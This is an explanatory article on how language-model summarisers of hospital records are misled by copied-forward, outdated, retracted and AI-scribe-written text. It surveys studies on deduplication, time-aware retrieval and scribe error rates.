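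Today's models don't rank phrases by an explicit count, but people sometimes ask them to treat repetition as a sign of quality. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) told five models to summarise only the points that several documents shared, a setting they called "trustworthy". The models made more mistakes than with an ordinary request, partly because they struggled to identify which points were shared. Following the instruction perfectly would make a summary of the heparin notes worse, since five documents share the error and only the log contradicts it.

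Belem and colleagues didn't vary the number of copies, so there is little direct evidence on whether pasting a line into more notes makes a model more likely to include it in a summary, although such an effect seems plausible.

### One observation counted four times

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient is on heparin, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then reads a note that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the next three notes are pasted copies of it, her estimate should stay at 80%, because staff would have pasted the line whether or not it was still true.

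A reader who takes the four notes for independent observations multiplies the odds by four each time:

$$1 \times 4^4 = 256, \qquad \frac{256}{257} \approx 99.6\%$$

This false certainty matters most when better evidence arrives. Suppose a log with no recent doses cuts the odds that the patient is on heparin by a factor of 20. A reader who counts the note once is left with odds of 4/20, or a 17% chance that the patient is on the drug. A reader who counts it four times gets 256/20, or 93%, and still believes the notes despite having seen the log.

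A repeated statement can be a new observation, as when a doctor checks the orders on day 4 and writes the same words. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence such partly independent reports provide in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. Each simulated source has its own reading of a fact and reports it three times, and each report may add a new mistake. Any single report is right 65% of the time. The table shows how many independent reports the agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to.

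| Correlation between reports | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Telling a model to count each source once is exactly right only when the reports are pure copies. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction in all 744 test cases, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones.

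Without the instruction, the four main models in the test discounted reports that shared a source, but not enough. As the correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.6, they reduced the weight of three agreeing reports by 0.26 on average, when the correct reduction was 0.43. They fell short even though the prompt specified which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated, information that a hospital summariser lacks.

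### Do models treat copies as confirmation?

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested the effect of duplicates using false claims about invented people, so no model could check the claims from memory. Four models read one or more news reports of each claim and judged it true or false. The copies had identical text but were attributed to different invented outlets.

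| False claims accepted (%) | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 0 |

Three copies of a report greatly increased acceptance by the two small models. Ten copies had a smaller effect, so acceptance doesn't simply rise with the number of copies. The increase from one report to three was not statistically significant for either Gemini model. Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise, and removing copies can't lower acceptance much in a model like that.

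The apparent number of outlets also affected how many claims the models accepted. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none and phi4 accepted 62%. Copied hospital notes look more like the case with several outlets, since doctors often paste from notes that someone else signed.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repetition could outweigh a better source. They gave 13 models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing, one attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. The models generally favoured the agency. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 favoured the user, although the repetition added no new source. Attributing a single table to two users had a much smaller effect, which suggests that the repeated text mattered more than the number of users cited. Telling the models that repetition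 should not influence their choice helped, but usually not enough.

Rewording duplicate documents may not weaken their effect. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of one document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. But when an answer changed, it took more paraphrases than distinct documents to change it, so the result doesn't show that a paraphrase influences a model more than a new source does.

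In the most relevant test for medicine, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5 to combine evidence from published trials for a medical claim, such as that erenumab prevents migraines. The model never mistook an exact repeat for new support. But when they added a second paper from the same trial, the model counted it as independent confirmation in all 15 attempts, five for each of three claims. When asked directly which of two papers came from a different trial, it was right every time. A model may therefore identify a shared origin but still ignore it when weighing the evidence.

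In these experiments, models judged claims or answered questions rather than writing summaries, and the models were mostly older or smaller ones. The results make it likely that copies can mislead a summariser, but they don't show how often this happens with hospital notes. Exact duplicates may be a minor problem for strong models. Notes that staff have pasted and lightly edited could be harder to handle, because they look more like separate documents.

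Repetition can also affect readers. *Illusory truth* is the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it before, and *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) cites research in which a single earlier exposure was enough. A doctor who has read the heparin line in several notes may be less inclined to question it in the summary.

### Removing copies with TRACE

Researchers tried removing repeated notes long before they gave notes to chatbots. Cohen and colleagues compared keeping only each patient's last note with removing notes that shared too many short strings of text. The second method gave significantly better text-mining results because it discarded less of the collection. Cahoon and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu and colleagues in which removing duplicates didn't worsen predictions from clinical notes and sometimes improved them.

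Cahoon and colleagues' own program, TRACE, also uses the provenance data that hospital software already collects. It works in five steps:

1. **Find the sources.** Epic logs which templates and earlier notes contributed to each note, but not which words came from where.
2. **Align the texts.** TRACE finds the longest run of characters that a note shares with each source, then repeats the search in the text before and after that run.
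3. **Ignore short matches.** It discards matches of fewer than 50 characters.
4. **Look for other repeats.** Some notes have no provenance data, so TRACE also splits all notes into sentences and paragraphs. It treats a long chunk as a template if it occurs in more than five patients' records, and as a copy if it occurs more than once in one patient's record.
5. **Cut the text.** It deletes templated text altogether and keeps the first instance of copied text.

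In the sample of 1,000 patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of all characters, or about 220,000 tokens per patient. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that if staff asked a model one question per hospital encounter, Stanford would save between $1.0 million and $13.6 million over three years, depending on the model.

They then checked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could still extract facts such as a patient's other diseases. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false facts, rose by 0.004 for liver-transplant patients and fell by 0.009 for women giving birth. These small changes are reassuring, but TRACE had removed only 24% and 31% of the text in those two groups, so the test doesn't cover cuts as large as the headline figure.

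It also doesn't show that summaries became truer. Cahoon and colleagues tested extraction and prediction, not summaries, and clinicians wrote the reference answers for extraction by reading the charts. If a chart wrongly listed a disease, a model could score a point for repeating it. Physicians checked the templated text that TRACE identified and judged at most 6.6% of its characters to be the author's own words. But Cahoon and colleagues had no reliable reference for copied text, so they didn't measure how accurately TRACE finds it.

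A simulation of news reports gives better evidence that removing copies can lead models to accept fewer false claims. In it, Metales and colleagues gave each false claim one original report and ten copies. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 33% of the false claims instead of 57%, while its acceptance of true claims barely changed. Gemini Flash's acceptance of false claims fell less, from 75% to 65%.

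### What de-duplication can lose

TRACE might not remove the heparin line. "Continue heparin" has 16 characters, so if it stands alone, TRACE would keep all the copies. It would remove them only as part of a longer pasted passage.

If a deduplication program did catch the repeated lines about heparin, the line it kept would at least have its original date. But the notes for the following days would contain nothing about heparin, and nothing in them would show a model whether the doctors had dropped it from the plan or the program had deleted it.

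De-duplication that keeps the first copy also keeps any mistake in it. In the case of the misread "PE", it could have left one false diagnosis instead of many, which would stop a model from counting the diagnosis several times but would not correct it.

Removing duplicates can also lose true information. Suppose a patient's penicillin allergy appears in the first note and staff copy it into every later one. TRACE keeps only the oldest mention, so a summariser that reads only recent notes misses the allergy. Or suppose a pharmacist asks about the allergy at each admission and records the answer in the same standard sentence. Each entry is a new observation, and deleting the later ones removes the evidence of those later checks.

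Small edits to copied text create another risk. A doctor might paste "Continue heparin 5,000 units under the skin every eight hours" from an earlier note and change "Continue" to "Stop". The rest still matches the earlier note and is just long enough for TRACE to remove, which could leave "Stop" with no indication of what to stop.

Duplicate detection also misses some copies. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited news reprints. At that rate, the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57%, and a missed copy looks like a second source. The program found none of the articles that language models had reworded. A different test, which checks for new names and numbers, caught most of those but only 17% of the cases in which journalists had reworked the same source.

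A safer approach would be to group copies while keeping a record of them. Krishna and colleagues point to the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical research, which tells reviewers to link all reports of one study and keep the useful information from each. When they gave GPT-5.5 study identifiers and told it to combine evidence by trial, it stopped counting the second paper as independent in both cases they tested, and still counted papers from other trials. Two smaller models didn't improve.

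Labels can also make a model too sceptical. When a label identified the copies as one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every false claim, but it rejected the true claims too. Without a label, it had accepted most claims from a single report. For hospital notes, a useful label would give the date and author of the original, list the notes that repeat it, and show when anyone rechecked it. Epic's logs could supply much of the copying history, but they don't show whether the doctor who pasted a line looked at the patient's orders first.

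## How do systems handle statements that used to be true?

An outdated statement such as "continue heparin" differs from a mistake because it was correct when written. Usually nothing in its wording shows that it no longer applies.

Similarity search ignores time, so it doesn't help distinguish current statements from outdated ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well, so their scores don't show which one is in force.

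### Three dates for one line

Database designers distinguish the time when a fact holds from the time when a system records it. Copying adds a third date.

| Record | Event time (when it was true or happened) | Writing time | Copying time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue heparin" in the day 6 note | Day 2 to the afternoon of day 3 | Day 2 | Day 6 |
| Stop order in the drug log | Afternoon of day 3 | Afternoon of day 3 | None |

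The heparin line in the day 6 note was written on day 2 and copied forward. A program that prefers the latest record goes by the note's date, so it chooses the note over the day 3 log. If it used the date the line was first written, it would choose the log.

Ignoring every repeated line isn't safe either, because doctors do restart drugs. Suppose a record contains "continue heparin", then "stop heparin", then "continue heparin" again. Either somebody pasted the last line from an old note, or the doctor restarted the drug after the bleeding ended. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, proves that no fixed rule can be right in both cases if it sees only the statements and their order. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, but the correct answers differ. A more capable model given the same input has the same problem, because the input doesn't show whether the last line records a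 new decision.

Yadav tested several memory programs on 130 changes from software fixes in which a new value replaced an old one. The programs received all the old statements, then all the new ones. A second test repeated the old statements at the end, as if somebody had reopened an old file, though the new values were still the correct ones.

| Method | Correct after old, new (%) | Correct after old, new, old again (%) |
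|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Most recent statements first | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| Memory that retires a replaced value | 98.5 | 10.8 |
| The same memory, but it never restores a retired value | Not reported | 97.7 |

The third method looked almost perfect until an old statement reappeared. An earlier paper, Yadav's *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), reported that this kind of memory cut outdated answers from 15–40% to about zero, but that result holds only if nobody repeats a statement that is no longer true. The fourth method fixes this by assuming that old values never return. It would handle the heparin case correctly, but it would be wrong about the patient whose doctors withheld Coumadin and restarted it six days later.

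Yadav's company makes this kind of memory software, and the model that answered the questions was small. Yadav also added the fourth method after seeing the third fail, and tested it on the same cases. Still, the failure follows from treating every repeated statement as new information, which a hospital summariser would also do if it relied on the dates on notes.

### What one outdated document does to an answer

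In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test of 96,124 questions from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. A program compared each article with its earlier version, and a small model picked out the edits that changed a fact. A larger model then wrote a question about each change, with a current answer and an outdated one. A standard search engine returned the outdated text in its top five results for 88% of the questions tested, and the current text for 87%.

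Ouyang and colleagues also gave three models the current passage together with other passages. They included today's date and each passage's date in the prompt, and instructed the model to prefer the newest information. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for "I don't know".

| Passages given | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
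|---|---|---|---|
| Current, plus two irrelevant | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| Current, plus one outdated, most relevant first | 73.0 | 50.9 | 33.9 |
| Current, plus one outdated, newest first | 83.9 | 55.6 | 7.8 |
| Current, plus one outdated, oldest first | 61.0 | 44.6 | 61.5 |

One outdated passage hurt performance far more than two irrelevant ones. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 70B did best when the newest passage came first, while Qwen did best when it came last. A developer who sorts a patient's notes by date would have to test which order suits the model.

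These models are from 2024, but newer ones can fail in the same way. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice or rules had changed, such as the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. They counted how often a model answered correctly without any documents but wrongly after reading one outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without documents, but got 74 of them wrong after reading an outdated one. Among four open models, the rate ranged from 17% for Llama 3.1 70B on software to 91% for the same model on medicine.

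The prompt partly explains the high rates. In the main test of the open models, it labelled the outdated document "most current" and included an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge. When Ahmed and colleagues removed both the label and the instruction, the smaller Llama model gave up 30% of its correct medical answers, down from 66%, and the smaller Qwen model gave up 37%, down from 75%. But a hospital gives much the same instruction when it tells its summariser to rely only on the notes.

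### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers not to rely on it. The paper's standing has changed, though its finding may never have been true. Retracted papers pose a similar problem for a summariser to outdated statements, because old copies and abstracts can circulate without the retraction notice.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, selected 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or questioned. GPT-4o-mini rated the quality of each paper 30 times from its title and abstract, and none of the resulting 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers, leaving out papers whose only fault was duplication or an ethical violation, and asked the model ten times whether each claim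 was true. Its answers were affirmative about two-thirds of the time. Some of the retractions may have been too recent to appear in the model's training data.

In a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models directly about 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The best model identified 18% of them as retracted and the worst 12%. The models' answers often cited the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title or abstract, which suggests that they were searching the supplied text instead of recalling what they had learned. The models recognised the retraction in eight of nine attempts when given the full text of three other retracted papers that had "RETRACTED:" in their titles.

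A model can't reliably work out from a paper's contents that a journal has withdrawn it. When Thelwall asked the same three models whether ordinary published papers contained "clear errors", all three answered yes for most papers, and one did so for at least 97% of the papers in every journal tested. An author's reputation is a poor guide too. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a reference list that included papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with many retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of his retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his valid ones as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt.

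*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, with five tasks for each paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight papers. The three products designed for researchers didn't complete all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of a topic, the nine tools included the retracted paper without a warning in 13% to 53% of cases. The tests took place in mid-2025, and paid versions may have done better.

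Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking every paper against the retraction notices in Crossref or PubMed, two large databases of publications, but they didn't measure how much this would help. The check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, though, and the results for papers with "RETRACTED:" in their titles suggest that models usually notice a clear label.

### Overruled law

Legal databases keep court decisions after later courts overrule them. Lawyers therefore use a citator, a service that marks decisions that are no longer good law.

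Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools. Seventy of the questions concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts. The tools made false statements, or cited sources that didn't support them, in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study gives no separate rate for overruled law, but it describes three ways in which such law reached the user:

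- **Through a newer case.** Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case that described *Casey*. Nobody had overturned that case, and the citator gave it a positive mark.
- **Through the overruling case.** Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had abolished it.
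- **With no citation.** Westlaw's tool repeated statements from overruled cases without naming them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the answer first and then suppresses citations to cases with a warning mark.

The first error closely resembles the heparin error, because a newer document that is still in good standing quotes an old rule. The document passes a status check because only the rule it quotes is outdated. In the third error, if Magesh and colleagues are right, a filter meant as a safeguard removed the reader's best clue that the claim was outdated but left the claim in place.

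These results date from spring 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that both companies have since released new products, which the study didn't cover.

### Ranking by date

The simplest remedy is to lower the score of older documents. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions with outdated text in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%. But the share with the current text also fell, from 87% to 70%, because a fact can be old and still true. A penicillin allergy recorded ten years ago, for example, would rank low even if the patient still had it.

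Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by combining similarity, date and signs that a document had been replaced. With accurate dates, this reduced the share of correct answers that models abandoned by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates, such as those copy-forward produces, could make the system favour the outdated document. *TimelyRAG* (2026), another time-aware ranking system, notes that regulations often state when they take effect, but that the relevant dates are harder to find in documents without such conventions. Doctors' notes mostly lack them.

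### Stating when a statement expired

A document's date shows its age but not whether it still applies. To separate the two, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their reversals and asked each question twice, with the same old document but different dates for the question. On the first date the document was still valid, and on the second it wasn't. The measure is

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{expired}}$$

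where $R$ is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer. A perfect model gives it every time while the document is valid and never afterwards, so $G = 1$. A model that ignores the date has $G = 0$.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
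| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models used an explicit expiry date almost perfectly, but barely reacted to the dates alone. Poor reasoning doesn't fully explain this, because a guideline from 2015 may well still be in force ten years later, and a model that sees only the dates has to remember from training that the guideline changed. Records should therefore include the expiry date wherever somebody knows it.

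Keeping the expired statement in the input can reduce accuracy, though. In another of Yadav's tests, a small model answered 95.4% of questions correctly when the input gave only the current value, and 84.6% when it also gave the old one in the form "was A; is now B". A summariser that must tell the doctor that the notes are wrong needs both values in its input.

### Following links to the replacement

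An expiry date shows that a statement has lapsed but not what replaced it. The replacement can be hard to find because it often uses different words. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026), an engineer asks whether a software security flaw is still unpatched. The original warning matches the question well, while the release note announcing the fix ranks 420th among 2,300 documents.

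Bacellar's method first searches by similarity, then looks for later documents about the same subject that formally replace the ones it found. Write $d \rightsquigarrow d'$ if $d'$ replaces $d$. From the first set of results $A$, the method aims to build

$$\text{cl}(A) = A \cup \{d' : d \rightsquigarrow d' \text{ for some } d \in A\}$$

and then to keep the documents that nothing else in the set replaces. If $A$ contains the order to start heparin, $\text{cl}(A)$ adds the order to stop it, and only the stop order remains. A pasted line replaces nothing, because it isn't an order, so its later date doesn't matter.

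A search counted as correct only if it returned the document now in force and didn't return any replaced document without a successor. The gains were large:

| Records | Similarity search (%) | With replacement links (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled Supreme Court cases | 17 | 93 |
| US drug approvals and recalls | 6 | 77 |
| Software security warnings | 27 | 98 |

In a further test on security warnings, 39% of GPT-4o-mini's answers using similarity search wrongly stated that no patch existed, compared with 16% using the links.

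The method depends on reliable links, which models may struggle to create from text. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions and asked which earlier cases each opinion had overruled. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were right for 73% and 71% of 236 opinions. GPT-5 was right for 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. Models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases, or picked a case that the opinion only discussed.

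In hospital records, an order to stop heparin can be linked to the order to start it because both refer to the same patient and drug. If heparin was stopped on day 3, software could use these orders to mark every later "continue heparin" as expired before a model reads the notes. This would be harder for an abandoned diagnosis, because doctors may not have recorded when they changed their minds.

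## What happens when AI-written text enters the record?

People wrote the outdated and mistaken notes described so far, but models now write clinical notes too. An *AI scribe* records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. Other tools summarise a patient's earlier notes and add the summary to the record. When another model later summarises the patient's history, its input includes these AI-written texts.

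This loop can hide a hallucination. In a test reported in *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. This was a hallucination because the recording doesn't support it, but if a doctor signed such a note, the allergy would become a source error. A later summary that listed it would be faithful to the record, and doctors might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

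AI summaries can also hide where an old error came from. Suppose a model summarises the heparin notes on day 7 and the hospital files the summary. The record now contains "Heparin continues" with a new date and new wording. A program that searches for pasted text may not flag it as a copy, and one that ranks newer documents higher will put it first.

Omissions also carry over into later records. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, give the example of a scribe that leaves out a patient's breathlessness, so the next clinician doesn't know the patient mentioned it. They point out that other notes, referrals, billing codes and AI tools may draw on the signed note.

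When developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, quality falls from one generation to the next. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) distinguishes this better-known problem from what happens in medical records. Training changes a model's parameters, so the damage can affect anything the model writes. In the documentation loop, only the input changes, so an error affects one patient's summaries. Correcting the note helps every later reader, unless other notes have already repeated the error. A better model may not help, because it will read the same record.

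### How often scribes get a consultation wrong

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations included 57 British primary-care appointments with actors as patients, 45 US clinic encounters and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Claude Opus 5 searched every note, flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model decided when they disagreed.

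The 618 findings that survived were spread over 177 notes, or 31.3%. Many findings describe the same mistake, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The largest groups were:

| Type of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication lists | 111 | Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
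| Missing diagnosis | 53 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" became a specific calendar date |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | The note of a telephone call listed examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | A heart tracing still to be booked became one performed that day |

In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. This mistake resembles the heparin error, except that the statement went out of date within seconds.

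These scribes didn't receive the patient's name or the date of the visit, which a hospital's system would normally supply. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The rate depends even more on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 of the notes and found errors in 27.8% when they told the models to reject any finding they could defensibly refute, but in 96.5% when they told Claude Opus 5 to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The "one in three" figure therefore reflects a strict definition of error, and a doctor reading the notes would probably want to change more of them.

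Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from mock consultations. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' 12,999 sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

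Most of the apparent gap comes from counting sentences instead of notes. The average note had about 29 sentences, so if the hallucinations fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{29} \approx 35\%$$

The two studies still don't measure the same thing, because Fox and colleagues also counted omissions and excluded errors that seemed unimportant. Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations, but only 17% of the omissions, could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

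Their average also covers 18 set-ups with very different results. With one prompt, GPT-4 produced four major hallucinations in 25 notes. When it had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing, it produced 25 major hallucinations. The best two set-ups produced one and two. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a scribe company, so they had an interest in showing that careful design reduces errors.

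Scribes may do worse on hospital wards, where several people talk at once. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) tested two older Claude models on transcripts of five simulated rounds. The models recorded 69% and 80% of the important details correctly, and omissions were the most common error. Junior doctors on the filmed surgical rounds described earlier got 67.6% of important points right, though the two studies chose and scored their details differently.

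An AI scribe can also copy an error made in the conversation itself. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a study of simulated consultations, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of an interpreter's 20 mistakes into their notes. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in translating the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in translating the clinician, presumably because the clinician's original words were easier for them to use.

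None of this shows that AI scribes make records less accurate. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, notes written by clinicians had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues had no human notes for comparison, but they cite a scribe company's study in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

### Reports from real clinics

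Several patients in England have found similar errors in their own records that staff had missed, according to *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a report by Healthwatch, the national patient watchdog. One, a health professional, spotted a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. Healthwatch warns that such errors may stay in the record if the patient doesn't catch them.

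Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes further cases that the watchdog collected. One summary omitted the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have the nerve damage that the test had ruled out. Another included an instruction for a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

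These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate. Healthwatch polled 4,039 adults about their attitudes to AI scribes, but the accounts of errors came from a separate survey of 44 volunteers. One volunteer said a clinic letter had been more accurate than usual. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians.

Feedback from doctors has the same weakness. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied 50,123 encounters in a US hospital system where doctors could comment on a scribe's notes. Errors in drug names, doses and instructions made up 18.5% of the safety-related comments. But doctors commented on fewer than 1% of encounters, and 415 of the 470 never commented. Some may have corrected errors without reporting them.

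A pilot with real patients comes closer to measuring how often AI scribes omit information. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. Fox and colleagues report that 18% of the evaluated notes had an accidental omission, close to the 15.4% in their own test. The physicians evaluated notes from their own consultations, so they may not have noticed when a note omitted something they had also forgotten.

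### AI summaries inserted into 300 hospital records

To test how AI-written notes affect a model that later reads them, Liu and colleagues added such notes to the records of 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates language models. A "reader" model received all the notes from an admission and wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary, which describes what happened during the stay. Liu and colleagues then compared this section with the clinician's version.

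They then repeated the test with extra notes of about 200 words inserted into each record. Some were summaries of the preceding notes by another model, Qwen3.8-27B. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text or standard template text at the same places. To make the inserted text a share $d$ of the final record, they added

$$\frac{dW}{1-d}$$

words to a record of $W$ words. A record of 6,000 words would need 2,000 more, or ten short notes, for the inserted text to make up a quarter of it.

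Inserting copied or templated text mostly left the results unchanged, but inserting AI summaries made them slightly worse. The table shows how the results for the main reader, Gemma 4 26B, differed between inserting AI summaries and inserting copied problem lists. A claim counts as supported or contradicted according to the clinician's summary.

| Inserted share of the record | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
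| Word overlap with the clinician's summary (points) | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Number of claims | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Share of claims supported (points) | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Share of claims contradicted (points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy, rated by a model from 1 to 5 | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

Word overlap fell for all seven readers that Liu and colleagues tested, but the effect was small. Even when inserted text made up half the record, rated accuracy fell by only about half as much as it ordinarily varies between two attempts at the same summary.

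The reader mainly added details that the clinician had left out, and the share of contradicted claims barely changed. Some of those details may have been true but unimportant. Reading them still takes up a busy doctor's time, but that is a different problem from a false statement about heparin.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the AI's writing style caused the drop in word overlap. They had Qwen reword the copied problem lists without changing their content. This changed word overlap by at most 0.07 points. The AI summaries lowered it by 0.28 to 0.92 points compared with the reworded lists, so the content of the summaries caused the drop. Qwen also did no better or worse than the main reader when it read its own summaries.

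No clinician wrote summaries for comparison, so the test doesn't show that AI summaries are worse than human ones. A doctor's summary of the same notes at the same length might have affected the reader in the same way.

### Possible diagnoses that nobody had considered

A more worrying experiment examined what Liu and colleagues call *diagnostic overcall*, in which AI-written text presents a diagnosis as an open possibility without support from the record. They give the example of a doctor who writes "local recurrence unlikely" about a cancer only because the patient keeps asking. A model might treat recurrence as a possibility the doctor is seriously considering.

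For each record, Liu and colleagues picked a diagnosis that didn't appear in it. Some were "related", meaning that they often accompany the patient's main illness, and others were "unrelated". Qwen rephrased one passage of a note, then made a second version that mentioned the diagnosis as possible. The reader summarised the record with each version. Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the summary of record $x$ mentions the diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. With $x$ as the rephrased record and $x^{+}$ as the one with the added diagnosis, the propagation rate is the average over all records of

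$$m(x^{+})\,[1 - m(x)]$$

A case therefore counts only if the diagnosis is absent from the summary before the insertion and present after it. For the accuracy scores in the table, another model rated each reader's summaries of the original records.

| Reader | Related diagnoses repeated (%) | Unrelated diagnoses repeated (%) | Rated accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2 | 23.9 | 2.72 |
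| Gemma 4 26B (main reader) | 24.6 | 16.1 | 2.66 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10.2 | 6.0 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2 | 6.5 | 2.48 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.92 |

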